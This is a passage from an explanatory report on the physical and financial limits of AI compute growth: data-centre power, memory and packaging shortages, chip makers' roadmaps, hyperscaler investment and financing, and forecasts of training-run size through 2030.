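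The amount of computing a data center gets from its power depends on its chips. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, or one H100 equivalent for every 630 watts. Epoch AI's projections for New Carlisle in 2028 work out to about 1,130 watts per H100 equivalent, because Amazon's chips are less efficient.

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the electrical power record. The next increases look slower. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which is 2.2 times New Carlisle's present power. The earlier rate would give about 3.5 times. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027,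 but it expects the computing record to catch up with its trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents.

Builders can finish a gigawatt data centre in about two years, but a grid connection can take longer if the utility has to build new lines and substations. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposed campuses would have their own power plants, separate from the grid. North America accounts for 80 percent of the power in the proposals Uptime identified in 2025. Developers will not build all of the proposed sites.

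By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses over five years, so companies can afford expensive power. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 9 percent, which is much cheaper than leaving the chip idle. Power is therefore more likely to delay large machines, as their owners wait for turbines and transformers, than to make them unaffordable.

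### Memory, packaging and factories

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, rather than the processor chips themselves, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An AI processor needs very fast memory close by. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and joining them with vertical wires. In advanced packaging, they place several of these stacks beside the processor on a base that carries thousands of fine connections.

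SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. New factories take years to build, and by Micron's estimate a bit of HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer as a bit of ordinary memory. Making more HBM therefore leaves less memory for phones and personal computers. The chief executive of SK Hynix has forecast that the memory shortage will last through 2030, but his company benefits when customers believe this and sign long contracts. Memory makers have also often responded to shortages by building too much capacity, and SK Hynix lost money in 2023 after prices collapsed.

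So far, the shortages have not stopped rapid growth. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its tensor processing units, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That was about 65 percent more than the previous quarter. The combined computing power of the units shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, more than all of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, had been growing 4.1-fold a year.

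The computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which recently started shipping.

If packaging and memory catch up, the factories that make the processors could become the next bottleneck, because neither TSMC nor ASML can expand quickly. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's leading AI processors, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns.

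### What chip makers promise by 2030

In recent generations of transistors, the gate covers three sides of a raised strip of silicon. In the newest ones, the channel consists of thin sheets of silicon, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control over leakage, so the transistor can work at a lower voltage.

The next change is to move the power wires to the back of the chip. Chips have usually received power through the same metal layers on the front that carry signals. Moving the power wires leaves more room for signals and shortens the path of the current, so less voltage is lost.

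Finer lithography comes from lenses and mirrors that collect light over a wider angle. The smallest detail a machine can print is about

*k*λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures the angle and *k* depends on the process. ASML's newest machines keep the wavelength of 13.5 nanometres but raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest detail about 1.7 times narrower.

The gains in this table are the companies' own claims, except for HBM4, whose figure comes from the industry standard. The dates are those the companies gave when they announced each step:

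| Step | Planned production | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2, gate on all sides | 2025 | 10–15% faster, or 25–30% less power, than its N3E process |
| TSMC A16, power from the back | Second half of 2026 | 8–10% faster, or 15–20% less power, than an improved N2 |
| TSMC A14, improved transistors | 2028 | 10–15% faster, or 25–30% less power, than N2 |
| Intel 14A, with ASML's newest machines | 2027, in trial quantities | 15–20% more performance per watt than Intel's 18A |
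| HBM4 memory | 2026 | Up to 2 terabytes a second per stack, compared with about 1.2 before |

TSMC also plans a version of A14 for 2029 that delivers power through the back of the chip. If this saves as much energy as it does in A16, multiplying the claimed gains gives chips that do 2.1 to 2.6 times as much work per joule as N3E. Better transistors alone cannot sustain the recent growth in performance per dollar, which would amount to a nearly fivefold rise in four years.

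Some of the rest could come from lower prices. Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but it compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with Nvidia's selling price, which includes a large profit. If competition forced Nvidia to accept a smaller profit, customers would get more computing for their money even if the chips didn't improve.

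Transistor density is improving even more slowly. TSMC says N2 is about 15 percent denser than N3E and A14 at least 20 percent denser than N2, a total gain of around 40 percent in five years. Moore's law would require a more than fivefold increase over the same period. Manufacturers can still double the number of transistors in a product by joining more pieces of silicon, and Nvidia's 2025 roadmap showed four large processor chips in one package for 2027. But this increases demand for advanced packaging, which was already scarce.

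### Who pays?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, investment by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. They would have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or spending their savings.

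Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's recent deals suggest he is about right. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion for buildings with a capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Chips and buildings together therefore cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

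A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt carries 5.75 percent interest, compared with 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Google gives similar support for the buildings. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers, since lenders agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

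The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It made this claim when introducing a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out computing power. Both views may be right about different borrowers. Anthropic's deals also depend on suppliers who profit from the chips they help to finance. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic, Broadcom and Google could all get into difficulty at once, and lenders might withdraw from the whole industry.

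The largest developers can also grow for a while by taking a bigger share of existing computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

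Keeping up fourfold growth would then require global AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 percent of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (the delay as chips exchange results). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. This was a forecast of what companies could do if they were willing to pay for it.

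The forecast was accurate for at least the first year. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4, released in March 2023, implies a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, whose training run is the largest in Epoch AI's records and is also estimated at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers have published too little about later models to continue the comparison.

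The machines themselves are still on schedule. Keeping up with the trend requires a run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2, running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, could do about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 100 days. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the site would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and the present estimate is 1.5 million.

To complete 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 8.6 months at a third of peak speed, a developer would need about 27 million H100 equivalents. That is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and seven times what Hyperion should have at the start of 2028. If computing power per watt keeps improving at the rate implied by the records for single sites, the machine would need about 5 gigawatts in 2030, which is the top of the range Epoch AI expected in 2024 for the largest campuses (1 to 5 gigawatts). At $45 billion a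 gigawatt, the machine would cost around $220 billion, nearly a third of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2026.

A developer could split the run among several sites, as companies have done on a smaller scale. But Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* warns that moving data between chips may become a serious problem beyond about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Processing much more text in each training step might solve this.

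In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Owen (2025) still expects growth to continue until 2030 and thinks the obstacles can be overcome. Sevilla and Edelman thought growth was already slowing, but expected a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by then, half the size that Epoch AI had called feasible.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his arguments concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Expanding this stage added little to the total cost while it was a small part of training, but once it uses as much computation as the rest, each further increase adds a lot.

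Ord's date fits the other evidence fairly well. Around 2027, training runs may reach their best length, and companies will have less computing power left to move into training. If growth since Grok 4 averaged only 2.5-fold a year, the largest run in mid-2030 would use about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is a quarter of what Epoch AI thought feasible, but still 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4.
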